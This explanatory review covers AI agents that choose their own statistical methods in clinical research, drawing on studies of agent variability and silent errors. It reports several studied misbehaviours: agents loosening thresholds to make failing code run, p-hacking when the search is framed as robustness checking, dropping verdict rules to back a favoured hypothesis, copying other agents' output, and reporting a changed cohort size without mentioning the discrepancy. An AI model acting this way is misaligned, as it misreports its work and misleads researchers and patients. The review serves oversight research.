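# Human oversight of AI systems that choose their own analysis methods in clinical research

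## What does it mean for an AI system to choose its own analysis methods?

Clinical research uses records about particular patients to make claims about patients in general, such as that a drug lowers blood sugar or that a gene is more active in people with a certain cancer. This requires many decisions about which patients to count, how to clean their data and which statistical model to fit. Statisticians and bioinformaticians traditionally made those decisions themselves and used software to carry them out. Some AI systems now make some of the decisions too. An *analysis agent* is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and revises its plan based on the results. Such agents work on data from trials, observational studies, and collections of scans or molecular measurements ("omics" data, such as the activity of thousands of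 genes in a tissue sample). The term does not cover AI that advises a doctor on the care of one patient.

### From raw records to a published claim

Suppose a research group has medical records, brain scans and gene-activity measurements from several hospitals, and wants to know how people with Alzheimer's disease differ from healthy people of a similar age.

The group first has to define its cohort, the people it will include in the analysis. It must decide what qualifies as Alzheimer's disease, which visit to use for a person who was scanned five times, and what to do with people who are neither healthy nor clearly ill. That last decision can affect many people. *NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) drew on a collection of 2,240 people with structural brain scans, of whom 770 had mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia. Its test of telling patients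 from healthy people left out those 770 and kept the other 1,470. Including them would have posed a different and probably harder question.

The next step is *preprocessing*, which covers everything analysts do to the raw data before the main analysis. For gene activity measured by RNA sequencing, *An AI Agent for Fully Automated Multi‐Omic Analyses* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that discards low-quality reads (short stretches of sequence), aligns the rest to a reference genome and counts how many fall on each gene. Somebody has to set the quality cutoff and choose which version of the genome to use. For brain scans, the choices include how much to blur the image to suppress noise and which background signals to subtract. In nearly every study, some values are missing, so the analyst either drops the person or fills in an estimate (imputing).

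*Data integration* combines data from different sites, instruments or types into one analysis. The group must decide how to correct for batch effects, which are differences between groups of samples caused by when, where or how a laboratory measured them rather than by biology. It must also decide how to handle people with incomplete data. Zhong and colleagues used a cohort of 1,470 people, but only 242 had all five kinds of data, so excluding people with incomplete data would have removed most of the cohort. The researchers kept everyone, and where a scan was missing they entered a neutral 50 per cent in place of the scan's prediction.

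Then the group picks a model, a list of characteristics to adjust for (age, sex, hospital), and a unit of analysis, which is easy to overlook. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026) insist in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* that when a study measures thousands of single cells from each donor, the independent observations are the donors, not the cells. The software will run with either as the unit.

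Diagnostics check whether the model can be trusted. The group must choose which data to hold back for testing, which score to judge the model by, and how bad that score must be before someone goes back and changes an earlier step. In interpreting the results, the group also decides whether to describe a difference as causal or only as an association, what to name a cluster of cells, and which results to show in the figures and which to leave unreported.

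An *analysis path* is the complete set of choices that turns one dataset into one reported result. Fifteen choices with two options each give 32,768 paths. Many will be unreasonable, but a good number will be defensible, and analysts who choose different defensible paths for the same data can reach different conclusions.

### Plans written before the results

Clinical researchers restrained this freedom long before AI agents existed, mainly with a *statistical analysis plan* (SAP). This document sets the populations, outcomes, models and rules for a study's analysis, ideally before anyone has seen the outcome data.

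A good plan starts from an *estimand*, the precise quantity that the study sets out to estimate. In *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted from an international standards body, an estimand specifies the treatments to compare, the patient population, the variable to measure in each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. It must also cover *intercurrent events*, which occur after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

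A diabetes trial with invented figures shows how much a result can depend on exactly which effect researchers estimate. The trial compares a new drug with placebo, and the outcome is the change after 24 weeks in HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels. For ethical reasons, patients whose sugar stays too high get a second, "rescue" medication, and most of these patients are in the placebo group. HbA1c falls by 1.0 percentage point on the drug, where hardly anyone needs rescue. On placebo it falls by 0.6 points if readings taken after rescue count, but the statisticians estimate that it would have fallen by only 0.2 points had no rescue been available. The drug's effect is therefore 0.4 points if the analysis includes readings taken after rescue, and 0.8 points if it estimates what would have happened without rescue.

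Neither number is a mistake, because they answer different questions. The smaller one compares the two treatments as patients would receive them, rescue included (FDA calls this the *treatment policy* strategy). The larger one describes a *hypothetical* world without rescue medication. The dispute comes up in real submissions. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, published slides on the diabetes drug dapagliflozin in which a sponsor proposed to exclude data after rescue and a statistical reviewer added an analysis that kept the HbA1c outcomes regardless. In code, the difference may be a single line that marks some readings as missing, but that line changes the question the analysis answers. FDA therefore wants the method to match the agreed estimand and to be described in enough detail that a third party could replicate it precisely.

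*Confirmatory* analysis tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, while *exploratory* analysis searches the data for hypotheses to test later. In the trial above, the confirmatory question is whether the drug lowers HbA1c at 24 weeks. If the researchers afterwards go through forty subgroups and notice that women over 60 did especially well, that analysis is exploratory. The finding might be true, but the data that suggested it cannot also test it independently. Drug approval rests mostly on confirmatory work. ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9*, a European research network's summary of the parent guideline, describes confirmatory trials as providing the main evidence of efficacy and safety.

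A system that revises its plan after seeing results suits exploratory analysis much better than work governed by a statistical analysis plan (SAP), which is meant to keep certain decisions fixed once anyone has seen the results.

### Pipeline, automated machine learning, assistant, agent

Much of the software in clinical research runs unattended, but most of it makes no choices. An analyst might, for instance, make the small decision to drop poor-quality blood samples before comparing patients with controls.

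In a fixed pipeline, people make all the choices before the analysis runs. For example, a person writes a cutoff into the script, and the script applies it to every sample. If 160 of 200 samples fail, the pipeline either drops them and continues, or crashes.

*Automated machine learning* tries many combinations of features, models and settings from a fixed set and keeps the one with the best score. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentomics-ML* that such tools generally assume the data is already in a suitable form, so a person still has to prepare the dataset and write some code. The quality cutoff would normally be set before the search begins.

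An assistant, such as a chatbot that writes code, produces a filter when the analyst asks for one. If 40 samples pass the filter, the analyst looks at them and decides what to ask for next.

An analysis agent examines the 40 surviving samples and decides for itself what to do next. It might plot the quality scores, find signs that one hospital stored its samples badly, and switch to a different filter. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by this ability to change its next step in response to an intermediate result, while staying within a defined objective and a set of permissions. Length and complexity don't matter under this definition, so a system that does one narrow job can be an agent, while a fixed pipeline with two hundred steps is not.

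The line between these systems and automated machine learning is blurry, because an automated search also reacts to results when it uses one score to pick the next combination. However, the search chooses among options that a programmer listed and aims for a score that a programmer chose, whereas an agent writes new code and can therefore add options that nobody listed. Ang and colleagues define agentic systems more broadly than Li and colleagues do, including any system that determines or revises at least part of the route from objective to output. Under that definition, planning the route once would be enough.

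### The loop, and the repair that changes the science

Most analysis agents follow a similar loop. They read the goal, plan, write code, run it, inspect the output, make repairs, and report the results. AutoBA, built by Zhou and colleagues, is an early and simple example. The user describes the data, gives their location, and states what the analysis should achieve (such as "identify differentially expressed genes"). The language model then drafts a plan that names the software and version for each step. It writes and runs code one step at a time. If the code fails, AutoBA adds the error message to the next prompt and asks the model for new code, repeating this until the code runs without errors.

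NeuroAgent, which prepares and analyses brain scans, inspects more. After a script has finished, a checking layer compares the output folder with a template. If the expected files are missing or have the wrong names or headers, the system rejects the step and the model has to write it again. In introducing this layer, Zhong and colleagues rightly say that "Success in execution does not imply correctness in science". But checking file names and headers still tests only the form of the output, since a badly aligned scan can have a perfect header.

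An AI system can change a study's methods while repairing a failed analysis. Many repairs are purely technical, such as correcting a misspelt command, installing a missing software package or fixing a wrong file path, and do not change the study. Ang and colleagues distinguish these from retries that change a quality threshold, the genome version, the statistical comparison or even the estimand. They want teams to record such retries as scientific decisions.

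An AI agent can change the analysis method while fixing an error. For example, an agent filters samples by quality, and the filter leaves an empty table. The next step needs at least a few rows, so it stops with an error. The agent treats this like any other failed run and loosens the threshold, because that is the quickest way to clear the error. The code then runs and produces a list of genes, but the list now depends on samples that the original rule had rejected as unfit. The rule may have been too strict, or the samples may really have been bad, in which case the empty table was the correct result.

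A workable test is whether the repaired code computes what the original code was meant to compute. Correcting a file path passes this test, but loosening a threshold fails it. The test is harder to apply when a program will not install and the agent substitutes another that does the same job, because two alignment programs may not count the same reads for every gene. NeuroAgent's own example of self-correction is also hard to classify. When the software fails to align a scan, the agent may widen the search or change the *cost function*, the formula that defines a good match, and try again without a person. This will usually be harmless, and a human technician would do the same. But Zhong and colleagues describe one retry mechanism that handles both "fix an import" and "adjust a parameter", and an error log does not show which of the two has scientific consequences.

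### What some published systems may decide

Agentomics-ML builds models that classify biological samples or sequences. Its designers fixed the order of work, which *DrugSAGE* (2026), a paper on drug-discovery agents, lists as nine steps per round, from planning and data exploration to a final evaluation. Within these steps, the agent itself chooses how to split the data for development, how to represent them, and which type of model to build and with what settings. After each round it reads the scores, writes a critique (noting, for instance, that the model is overfitting) and uses it in the next round. Martinek and colleagues withhold the final test data from the agent throughout, so it cannot tune its choices to them. The agent also receives data that are already labelled, so people have settled the outcome and the cohort before it starts.

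*GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a team of language-model agents to search for genes associated with a disease or trait. The agents receive written guidelines for the whole job, divided into units such as loading data, extracting clinical features and normalising. At each point an agent may advance to the next unit, revise an earlier one, skip an optional one, or backtrack and try another route. The agents choose which cohorts to analyse, how to turn free-text patient descriptions into variables, and how to adjust for confounders. Two of the agents are called "Code Reviewer" and "Domain Expert", but they are also language models. In this design, people wrote the guidelines and edited the units by hand before the analysis began.

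Why allow the agents to depart from the set order at all? Liu and colleagues tested that. They scored the gene lists by F1, which combines the share of listed genes that are right with the share of right genes that the list contains. GenoMAS reached 60.5 per cent, against 71.6 for human experts. With the agents confined to a fixed order, the score dropped to 51.3. More freedom does not automatically help, however: Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent that plans for itself, got 14.8 per cent with the same guidelines. (Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system's home ground, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.)

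NeuroAgent turns a request in plain language into a plan. It works out which types of scan the question needs, adds steps that the user did not mention, writes the preprocessing code, merges the results into one table and selects a model. If the agent cannot fix a failure within its permitted number of retries, the system passes the case to a researcher, who can also step in on decisions such as how to allocate the tasks. Because only a technical failure triggers this handoff automatically, the system will not flag an analysis that runs without errors but uses a questionable parameter.

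PROTEUS, which Qu, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automating Exploratory Multiomics Research via Language Models*, is the most autonomous of these systems. It is designed to work without human input after it receives a dataset and a short description. It picks its own research question, such as whether the protein STAT3 is associated with patients' survival. It breaks the question into smaller relationships, selects from 41 statistical tools, sets their parameters, and writes up hypotheses before choosing the next question. Its retry loop is designed to adjust parameters in response to earlier results as well as error messages. It produced 360 hypotheses from ten cancer datasets. All of this is exploratory analysis, and Qu and colleagues present it that way.

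### Semi-autonomous systems

A *semi-autonomous* system takes some of these decisions alone and leaves others to people. Li and colleagues apply the term to Robin, which proposes hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses the resulting data, while humans review its work and carry out the experiments. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoBA as needing a person in the first and last stages but not in the middle one, where the system plans the analysis, writes the code and runs it. In NeuroAgent, people intervene mainly when something goes wrong. All three could be called semi-autonomous, but they leave quite different things to human judgement.

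For that reason, Li and colleagues define autonomy for each action rather than for a whole system. An agent might choose an analysis by itself but need approval to change the cohort. Ang and colleagues also separate ability from permission, so an agent that can rewrite the statistical model may not be allowed to do so in the primary analysis. A system's design can also limit its choice of methods without adding a reviewer. CellAtria, an AstraZeneca system for single-cell data, runs a standardised set of tools instead of writing new code for each study. *Agentic genomics* describes this design as putting reproducibility ahead of flexibility.

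## How much do the conclusions depend on the methods the system picks?

An analysis agent can reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on the methods it picks. How often this happens varies widely between experiments, partly because only some researchers told their agents exactly what to measure. Researchers had already measured the same problem in people.

### Human analysts with the same data

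In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams one dataset about football and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). A result usually counts as significant when its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. The teams had analyzed the data in different but defensible ways, so neither group had necessarily made a mistake.

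Two years later, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave many teams the same brain-imaging dataset, and again the conclusions varied. Raw scans go through many preprocessing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis, which leaves a lot of room for analyses to differ. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, note that the spread between those teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any one team's analysis. A published confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, so someone who reads a single team's paper sees only part of the total uncertainty.

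Bertran and colleagues cite medical research by Madigan and colleagues (2013) on the effects of drugs in large populations. Estimates for the same drug and outcome can change direction or lose statistical significance when researchers switch to another study design or database. For example, a drug might seem to raise the risk of a heart attack in one insurer's records and lower it in another's. Patel and colleagues (2015) studied one source of this instability, which covariates (characteristics such as age, smoking or income) researchers adjust for.

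### Nearly 5,000 automated analyses

Bertran and colleagues repeated the football exercise with agents in place of teams, and added two datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI tools change how long programmers take over a task. The other came from American election surveys going back to 1948, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and a fixed estimand, so two agents could not disagree merely because they chose to estimate different things. The agents decided how to clean the data, how to handle missing data, and which covariates and model to use.

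The experiment used four language models and five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to bring to the work. One persona was neutral. The sceptical persona instructed the model to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and the enthusiastic one to believe it was true. A fourth instructed it to search many specifications for the strongest defensible support. The fifth added orders to maximise the evidence by any means and to leave that purpose out of its report.

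This produced 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty, which left 3,303 runs.

Even among the runs that passed, agents working on the election data disagreed about the direction of the effect. Bertran and colleagues trace the disagreement to the number of covariates, the type of regression, how the agents calculated standard errors, and whether they pooled the survey years. In the programming trial, agents differed in their model structure, their covariates, and how they handled tasks with a recorded time of zero. With the football data, they differed in the type of model, how they treated rare events such as red cards, and whether their standard errors allowed for related observations. Bertran and colleagues do not say how much of the spread each choice explains.

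The conclusions also depended heavily on the persona. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial.

The largest of those gaps comes from an agent explicitly told to cheat within the limits of convention, an instruction few researchers would give. The sceptical and enthusiastic personas, which are closer to how people actually prompt these systems, differed only modestly from each other. The 66-point gap therefore shows how far someone can push an agent on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of how far an agent drifts in ordinary use.

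The auditor rejected 57 per cent of runs from the most aggressive persona and 21 per cent from the sceptical one, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. The auditor was itself a language model, one of the four that had done the analyses, and it did not reliably notice when an agent had read the direction of an effect backwards. Agents made this mistake in under 1 per cent of runs, and the researchers corrected it with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the verdict.

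### When one choice explains most of the disagreement

Gao and Xiao measured how much each choice contributes. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for one large American stock fund and had each agent test six hypotheses about whether measures such as trading volume and volatility had changed over time. The agents worked in isolated containers. In trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied other agents' output.

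For trading volume, a single choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variance between agents. Those that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent a year. Both can be right, since the dollar figure also rises when the share price does. Nobody had told the agents which estimand to use, and they picked different ones, as in the diabetes trial with and without rescue medication.

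Other choices seem more technical. Many agents judged the market's efficiency by autocorrelation, a measure of how well one price movement predicts the next. Agents that ignored its sign found a typical change of +1.6 per cent a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6 per cent. A choice can also explain most of the variation between estimates without changing them much. The decision to work with logarithms explained 88 per cent of the variation in one measure of trading cost, but the middle half of those estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other, around a fall of 6.2 per cent a year.

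Gao and Xiao then gave each agent written reviews from AI reviewers and let it revise its work, to test whether the agents would come closer to agreement. Although 42 per cent of agents changed their measure, the spread of estimates stayed almost the same because the changes went in no particular direction.

Next, every agent saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 per cent, but across all agents it grew for some hypotheses and shrank for others. On trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. It is hard to see what argument could have persuaded both groups, and Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to imitation.

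A research group that lets several agents read each other's drafts before they report should therefore not treat their agreement as confirmation.

### Agents whose estimates matched those of people

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a more reassuring result, at least about the numbers. They ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on a question that 73 human teams had already analysed, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

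The estimates from Claude Code and Codex were close to those of human teams. In a sample of 20 human teams, 59 per cent of the fitted models had a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 77 per cent for Claude Code and 61 per cent for Codex. The verdicts were also similar. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three of its 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

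The agents reached their results using a variety of methods. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, nearly three times as many as Codex, and no agent's model matched any human team's model on all 174 recorded decisions. On some decisions, however, the agents' choices varied less than the human teams' choices. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, and both agents rarely included eastern Europe, while a quarter of the human teams included it. The choice of countries had been an important source of disagreement between the human teams. The equivalent choice in a clinical study is which patients to include in the cohort.

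### Why the studies disagree about disagreement

These studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared whole distributions of estimates, with dozens of models from a single run. Differences between methods have a good chance of cancelling out in such a distribution, especially when most effects are close to zero. Bertran and colleagues compared one headline result per run, which is also what a reader of a clinical paper gets.

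The spread in conclusions also depends on how much of the question is left open. Gao and Xiao let agents decide what "volume" meant, which produced nearly all of the disagreement about volume. Bertran and colleagues ruled out that source of disagreement by fixing the estimand, but their agents still disagreed. A precise question therefore removes some of the spread, but far from all of it.

How much the results vary also depends on which models the agents run on. In Gao and Xiao's study, 87 per cent of the Claude Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Claude Opus agent used a different measure. When the researchers repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range of the estimates shrank from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. Anyone who had tested only Codex would have concluded that agents largely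 agree about trading volume.

That last result should worry a clinical team more than it comforts them. Suppose a team runs one model 20 times on a patient registry and gets nearly the same answer every time. Perhaps the answer is robust, or perhaps the model always handles missing values in the same way. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat the 164-team finance study and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted the same kind of trend line, and none tried an approach that 58 per cent of the human teams had used. (The instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have nudged them towards a trend line.)

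### The arithmetic of searching

Variation between analysis paths does the most damage when somebody, or some system, picks the path by its result.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and an analyst tests it against 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all 20 show no effect is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 per cent.

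This calculation assumes the tests are independent, but 20 analyses of the same outcome in the same patients are not. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, that imbalance will affect the results whether the analyst adjusts for age alone or for age and smoking. The average number of false positives per dataset is still one (20 tests at 5 per cent each), but most datasets have none and a few have many. In the extreme case, where all 20 analyses are effectively the same, 5 per cent of datasets give 20 false positives and the rest give none.

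Between these extremes, the chance of at least one false positive depends on how closely the analyses resemble each other. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, it is roughly 42 per cent. At a correlation of 0.9 it is roughly 15 per cent, which is still three times what the reader of the paper believes. (Both figures assume normally distributed test statistics.)

The 64 per cent figure is therefore too high for one outcome analysed 20 ways. But 20 analyses is a modest number for an agent. Claude Code averaged 53 models per run on the immigration question without being told to hunt for a result.

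An agent can also raise the false positive rate without running many tests, if it picks a promising subgroup (like the women over 60 in the diabetes trial) and tests only that. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give a minimum-wage example in which an agent focuses on teenagers because their employment seems to have changed more than that of adults. The resulting p-value is too small even if the agent runs the test correctly.

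Gunsilius and colleagues tested four agents on simulated data in which every true effect was zero, asking for "one compelling, defensible finding". Honest testing would give a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. The agents reported one in 54 to 98 per cent of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88. The prompt strongly encourages a positive finding, so these figures should not be taken as the error rate of an ordinary analysis. But a researcher could plausibly ask an agent to "see if there's anything interesting in this cohort", which is a fairly similar request.

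The agents sometimes tried to correct for their own searching with standard adjustments for multiple tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

Their own remedy relies on something that is impossible with people: they wipe the agent's memory and run it again. After the agent has chosen an analysis, they replay it on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so more often in subsamples where that analysis looks good, the results are driving the choice. An agent that is twice as likely to pick an analysis when the p-value is 0.03 or lower has in effect doubled that p-value to 0.06. On data about immigration and welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its search and still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when it was significant.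 In simulations, the correction brought false positives back to nearly 5 per cent. It requires many repeat runs, however, and it does not cover a human who rewrites the prompt after seeing a disappointing answer. (The m-value of Miao, Pritchard and Zou deals with a related question, how extreme a reported result is among those that other defensible paths give.)

### The pull of a wanted answer

Most researchers hope for a particular result, and an agent can often infer it from the prompt. *P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. In February 2026 Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex would do this, using four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. When users asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and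 called it scientific misconduct. When users described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more room for choice.

This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the agent to refuse improper requests. The agents recognised the crude request but went along with the respectable one, although both led to the same search. Statisticians recommend exploring how far an estimate moves under other reasonable methods, so a check that looks only for suspicious wording in the prompt would miss a request framed that way.

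Alizadeh and colleagues found that asking an agent to favour a hypothesis can also change its conclusion while its estimates stay about the same. They first told both agents to act as a researcher who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts hardly changed. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs to 18, though its estimates were similar to before. Codex went from 3 to 5.

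The difference was mostly that Claude Code left out its rule for reaching a verdict. In ordinary runs, it often wrote one down before it started, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no explicit criterion for a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Only three runs openly loosened a rule. A reviewer who checked the regression tables would have found little wrong with them, because the problem was in the sentence interpreting them.

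Balani and Panda studied that last step by itself. They gave one unnamed language model short summaries of invented results and asked it what the data showed. The summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect caused by a confounder, convincing evidence of no effect, or a study too small to tell. The researchers phrased the request neutrally, asked for honesty, demanded brutal criticism, or asked for any sign of significance. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A second model judged whether each of the 480 answers had got the facts wrong (a factual shift) or had kept the facts but slanted the language (a tonal shift).

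With a neutral request, the model made almost no factual errors. When asked for brutal criticism, it dismissed the real effect in 97 per cent of answers. It found reasons to distrust the numbers, such as the sample size or suspiciously uniform effects, without inventing any figures. This suggests that telling an agent to be ruthless to avoid flattery can lead it to reject real effects.

The other extreme result came when the study was too small to show whether there was an effect and the request was to look for significance. The judge marked all 30 answers as factually wrong. Most of them did not claim an effect, but wrongly said that the study showed there was none. In a small trial with few side effects, this error would turn "we cannot tell whether the drug harms the liver" into "the drug does not harm the liver".

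Changes of tone were much more common than changes of fact. When the data convincingly showed no effect, the search for significance produced no factual errors but slanted 90 per cent of the answers. Balani and Panda argue that a visible confounder blocks both kinds of distortion almost entirely. Their figures support this for facts, with no errors in 120 answers, but not for tone, since brutal criticism slanted 83 per cent of the answers about confounded data. The whole experiment rests on one model's judgement of another's prose, so I put more weight on the large contrasts than on the exact percentages.

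### How far this carries over to patients

None of these experiments with agents used patient data. The agents analysed simulated data and data on football, programming, elections, share trading, immigration and political science. The medical evidence comes from studies of human analysts by Madigan, Patel, Botvinik-Nezer and their colleagues. Those studies show that results from clinical and imaging data can be just as sensitive to the choice of method, but none of the work reviewed here measured how much agents' results would vary on a hospital registry or a set of tumour samples.

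The evidence from other fields probably applies best to observational studies. An agent working with hospital records has to choose covariates, a model and a way to handle missing values, and Bertran and colleagues' agents differed on much the same choices. A confirmatory trial should leave an agent fewer choices, because the statistical analysis plan settles many of them in advance.

Two further results support that expectation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it if they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published estimates about immigration and social policy. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69 per cent of the estimates and Codex matched 78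 per cent, but they almost never matched the exact figures. They reproduced the figures exactly when they had the original code.

Many of the details missing from the written description were mundane. For instance, it omitted how to handle 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the household income column. Gaps like this changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. Clinical databases also use special codes for missing values, and an agent that mistakes one for a real measurement will get no error message.

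## What errors appear when an agent's statistical analysis of patient data goes unreviewed?

A *silent error* is a mistake that raises no software error and leaves a plausible-looking result. Finding one usually requires a correct analysis for comparison, which researchers rarely have because they run the analysis to learn the answer. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* by giving an agent a clinical dataset that ophthalmologists had already analysed and published with their code.

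### One eye hospital's data, 27 runs

The data cover 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated these eyes with repeated injections between 2008 and 2020. Vision is scored by the number of letters a patient can read on a standard chart. In the original study, published in 2021, Fu and colleagues examined how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer. Fu also co-wrote the 2026 study, and the person who did the original analysis confirmed the checks on the agent's code.

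Wu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in three modes. In Chat, the model could not run scripts on its own. In Code, it wrote files and ran them on the user's computer. In Cowork, it had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language.

There were also three levels of instruction. At the first, the agent received only the data and column descriptions, and proposed research questions. At the second, it also received the three outcome definitions, wrote its own statistical analysis plan and carried it out. At the third, it followed a plan that the investigators had written from the original paper's methods. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 27. The 18 runs at the second and third levels called for an analysis, and 17 of them produced one.

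Three statistics recur in the results. A *Kaplan-Meier estimate* gives the share of eyes that have not yet had an event at each point in time, using data from all eyes, including those whose follow-up ended early. A *hazard ratio* compares how fast an event happens in two groups at any given moment, so a ratio of 1.43 means a rate 43 per cent higher. *Concordance* is the share of pairs of eyes for which a model correctly predicts which one has the event first. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

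The original analysis of the first outcome, reaching 70 letters, included 5,978 eyes. An eye that started with five more letters of vision reached that level at 1.434 times the rate. The agent's runs compare as follows:

| Who wrote the plan | Mode | Eyes included (original: 5,978) | Hazard ratio for starting vision, per five letters unless marked (original: 1.434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chat | 5,794 in all three runs | crashed; 1.075 per letter; 1.075 per letter |
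| Agent | Code | 5,794 in all three runs | 1.075 per letter in all three runs |
| Agent | Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Investigators | Chat | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.260; 1.219; about 1.430 |
| Investigators | Code | 5,978 in all three runs | 1.264; 1.436; about 1.430 |
| Investigators | Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; no result | 1.433; 1.261; no result |

These figures follow the results table published by Wu and colleagues, which disagrees with their text in three places. The table lists seven runs with 5,794 eyes, rather than the six given in the text. One completed run with the investigators' plan has 5,809 eyes in the table, although according to the text all such runs had the correct number. The table also lists five runs that reported the hazard ratio per single letter, one more than the text.

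### What the agent did well

The agent proposed 18 research questions, which two graders scored at 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions concerned one conspicuous yes/no column, which recorded whether a patient had completed the initial course of injections. Three questions were hard to answer because the data lacked the necessary variables.

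The agent chose the right kind of model in all nine of its own plans. It also proposed sensible additions, such as a method to account for patients who stop treatment before their vision can decline.

The Kaplan-Meier estimates were almost identical in every completed run. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years, the median time an eye stayed there was 0.54 years, and the median time to fall to 35 letters was 8.65 or 8.66 years. The numbers in the written summaries nearly always matched the logs of what the code had computed, so the agent was not making up its results. Most of its errors arose when it turned the plan into code, and someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect them.

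### 184 missing eyes

In seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan, it left out 184 eyes, about 3 per cent of the cohort. Wu and colleagues traced this to a strict inequality. For example, if a study includes patients aged 50 or over but the code uses "greater than 50" instead of "greater than or equal to 50", it excludes everyone aged exactly 50 without producing an error message.

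The missing eyes barely changed the headline results. The Kaplan-Meier median stayed the same, and so did the hazard ratio for starting vision once it was on the same scale. The small effect was luck, because a cutoff can fall on a value that many patients share. Many clinicians round blood pressure to the nearest ten, for example, so a cutoff at 140 would put a large group of patients exactly on it.

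When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the original paper in separate sessions without the data, it correctly recalled the published cohort size of 5,978. But during the analysis it reported 5,794 and did not mention the difference.

When the investigators wrote a more explicit plan that spelled out who was eligible, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

### A variable that the plan had excluded

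A second error occurred even though the investigators had explained in their plan why they left the number of injections out of the Cox model, the regression that produces the hazard ratios.

The number of injections is an awkward variable because it partly depends on the outcome. An eye that takes four years to reach 70 letters has time for far more injections than one that takes four months. If a model includes the count, injections can appear to slow recovery, and their estimated effect can include some of the effect of starting vision.

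All eight completed runs that followed the investigators' plan included the count anyway. A footnote to the results table describes the fault slightly differently, as a failure to treat the count as changing over time. The hazard ratio for starting vision was 12 to 15 per cent too low in four of the runs and almost exactly right in the other four. It isn't clear why the same mistake distorted only half of the runs, but a reviewer who compared the results with the published hazard ratio would have passed four models that broke the plan.

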